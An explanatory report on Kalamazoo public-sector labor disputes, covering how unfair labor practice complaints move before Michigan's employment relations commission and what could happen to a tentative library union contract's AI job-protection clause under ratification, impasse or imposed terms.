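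The faculty union at Kalamazoo Valley Community College accused the college of unlawfully refusing to treat a program coordinator's job as part of the bargaining unit. The administrative law judge found that the college had not broken the law, because the job was new and not, as the union alleged, an existing museum position. The union did win a separate petition to include the job, according to the commission's list of decisions for *June 2025* (2025).

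A complaint can take months to reach a hearing. KRESA's instructors filed their first by early September 2025, according to WMUK's *Instructors' union files an unfair labor practice complaint against KRESA* (2025). The commission was originally due to hear it in December. By then the union had filed five more, and the hearing had moved to January 2026, according to WMUK's *KRESA instructors' union files four more unfair labor practice complaints* (2025). If the library's unions filed in October and their case moved at the same pace, they would get a hearing in about February 2027.

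A decision can take much longer. The commission's list for *June 2026* (2026) includes a case about an employer's failure to provide information. The case number suggests the union filed it in February 2023, more than three years earlier. Another complaint on the list, by an individual, Carol Novak, against the Detroit Federation of Teachers, failed in only about five months. Novak had already received the disputed payment, so there was little left to decide.

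If the library's unions won, the commission could order the library to hand over the information, stop withholding it and post a notice for employees about the violation. The commission can order reinstatement or back pay in other kinds of cases, but it could not fine the library, set the aides' wage or write an AI clause. The unions might win and get a number a year or more out of date, long after settling the contract.

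This makes the complaint more useful for putting pressure on the library than for getting the figure. The library could decide to disclose the fee voluntarily, and many complaints settle before a hearing. But the complaint could also harden the library's position and add to the legal bills the unions object to.

### Where the talks stood in early December

The October 1 story is the latest known report on the negotiations. As of December 5, 2026, there were no known reports that the unions had filed the complaint, that a mediator had joined the talks, that the two sides had settled on pay, or that union members or the trustees had voted. Any of these could have happened without news coverage, since a library contract is a small local story.

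The trustees had meetings scheduled for October 26, November 23 if needed, and December 7 at the Oshtemo branch, according to the Kalamazoo Public Library. They have to vote on a contract in public, so the minutes would show any approval. The December 7 meeting is the last scheduled before three trustees' terms end.

Mediation would be the usual next step if the library talks were stuck. Kalamazoo's public schools and their teachers agreed to it in October 2026, after the teachers had picketed and spoken at a school board meeting. The two sides were deadlocked mainly over pay and class sizes (McNeill, 2026, *Teachers, Kalamazoo Public Schools enter mediated contract talks*). Five weeks later they still had no contract, Arney reported.

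### What could happen to the AI term

The unions cannot enforce the AI term until a contract takes effect, but they would have some protection before then. If the library bought a cataloging system and laid off a library assistant, the support staff union could complain to the commission that the library had changed working conditions without bargaining. The union could also cite the tentative agreement as evidence of bad faith, because the library would be doing what its negotiators had just agreed not to do. The library might answer that the old contract already allowed layoffs.

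If union members rejected a proposed contract, the negotiators would most likely reopen the articles that members disliked. In Kalamazoo, pay is a more likely cause of rejection than AI. But negotiators often agree at the start that no article is final until the whole contract is. Under that rule, the library could offer higher wages in return for weaker AI protections, and the unions would have to decide whether the raise was worth the concession.

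If the unions have separate contracts, the aides could ratify theirs while the librarians reject theirs. The aides could then have an AI clause in force while the librarians, whose jobs the aides most wanted to protect, had none.

The library could also claim that the talks had reached an impasse, or genuine deadlock. If the unions objected, the commission would decide, looking at how long the two sides had bargained and whether either was still willing to compromise. The commission has also treated fact finding as part of bargaining, so a union that requests it can usually delay the point at which an employer may impose terms.

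The unions' complaint could matter because an employer that withholds information needed for bargaining may be unable to claim a genuine impasse. The lawyer's fee probably has too little to do with the wage dispute to have that effect. Refusing to provide payroll or insurance data would be a more serious obstacle for the library.

If the talks reached a genuine impasse, the library could impose its final offer. That offer would probably include the AI term, since the library has reportedly accepted it and would risk another complaint by dropping it. But imposed terms are not a contract, so they would not bind the library for three years. The unions also generally could not take a new dispute about them to an arbitrator, because arbitration requires both sides' consent. The library would have to bargain before changing the AI term, but a librarian who lost a job to software might have to rely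 on a complaint to the commission and wait months or years for a ruling.
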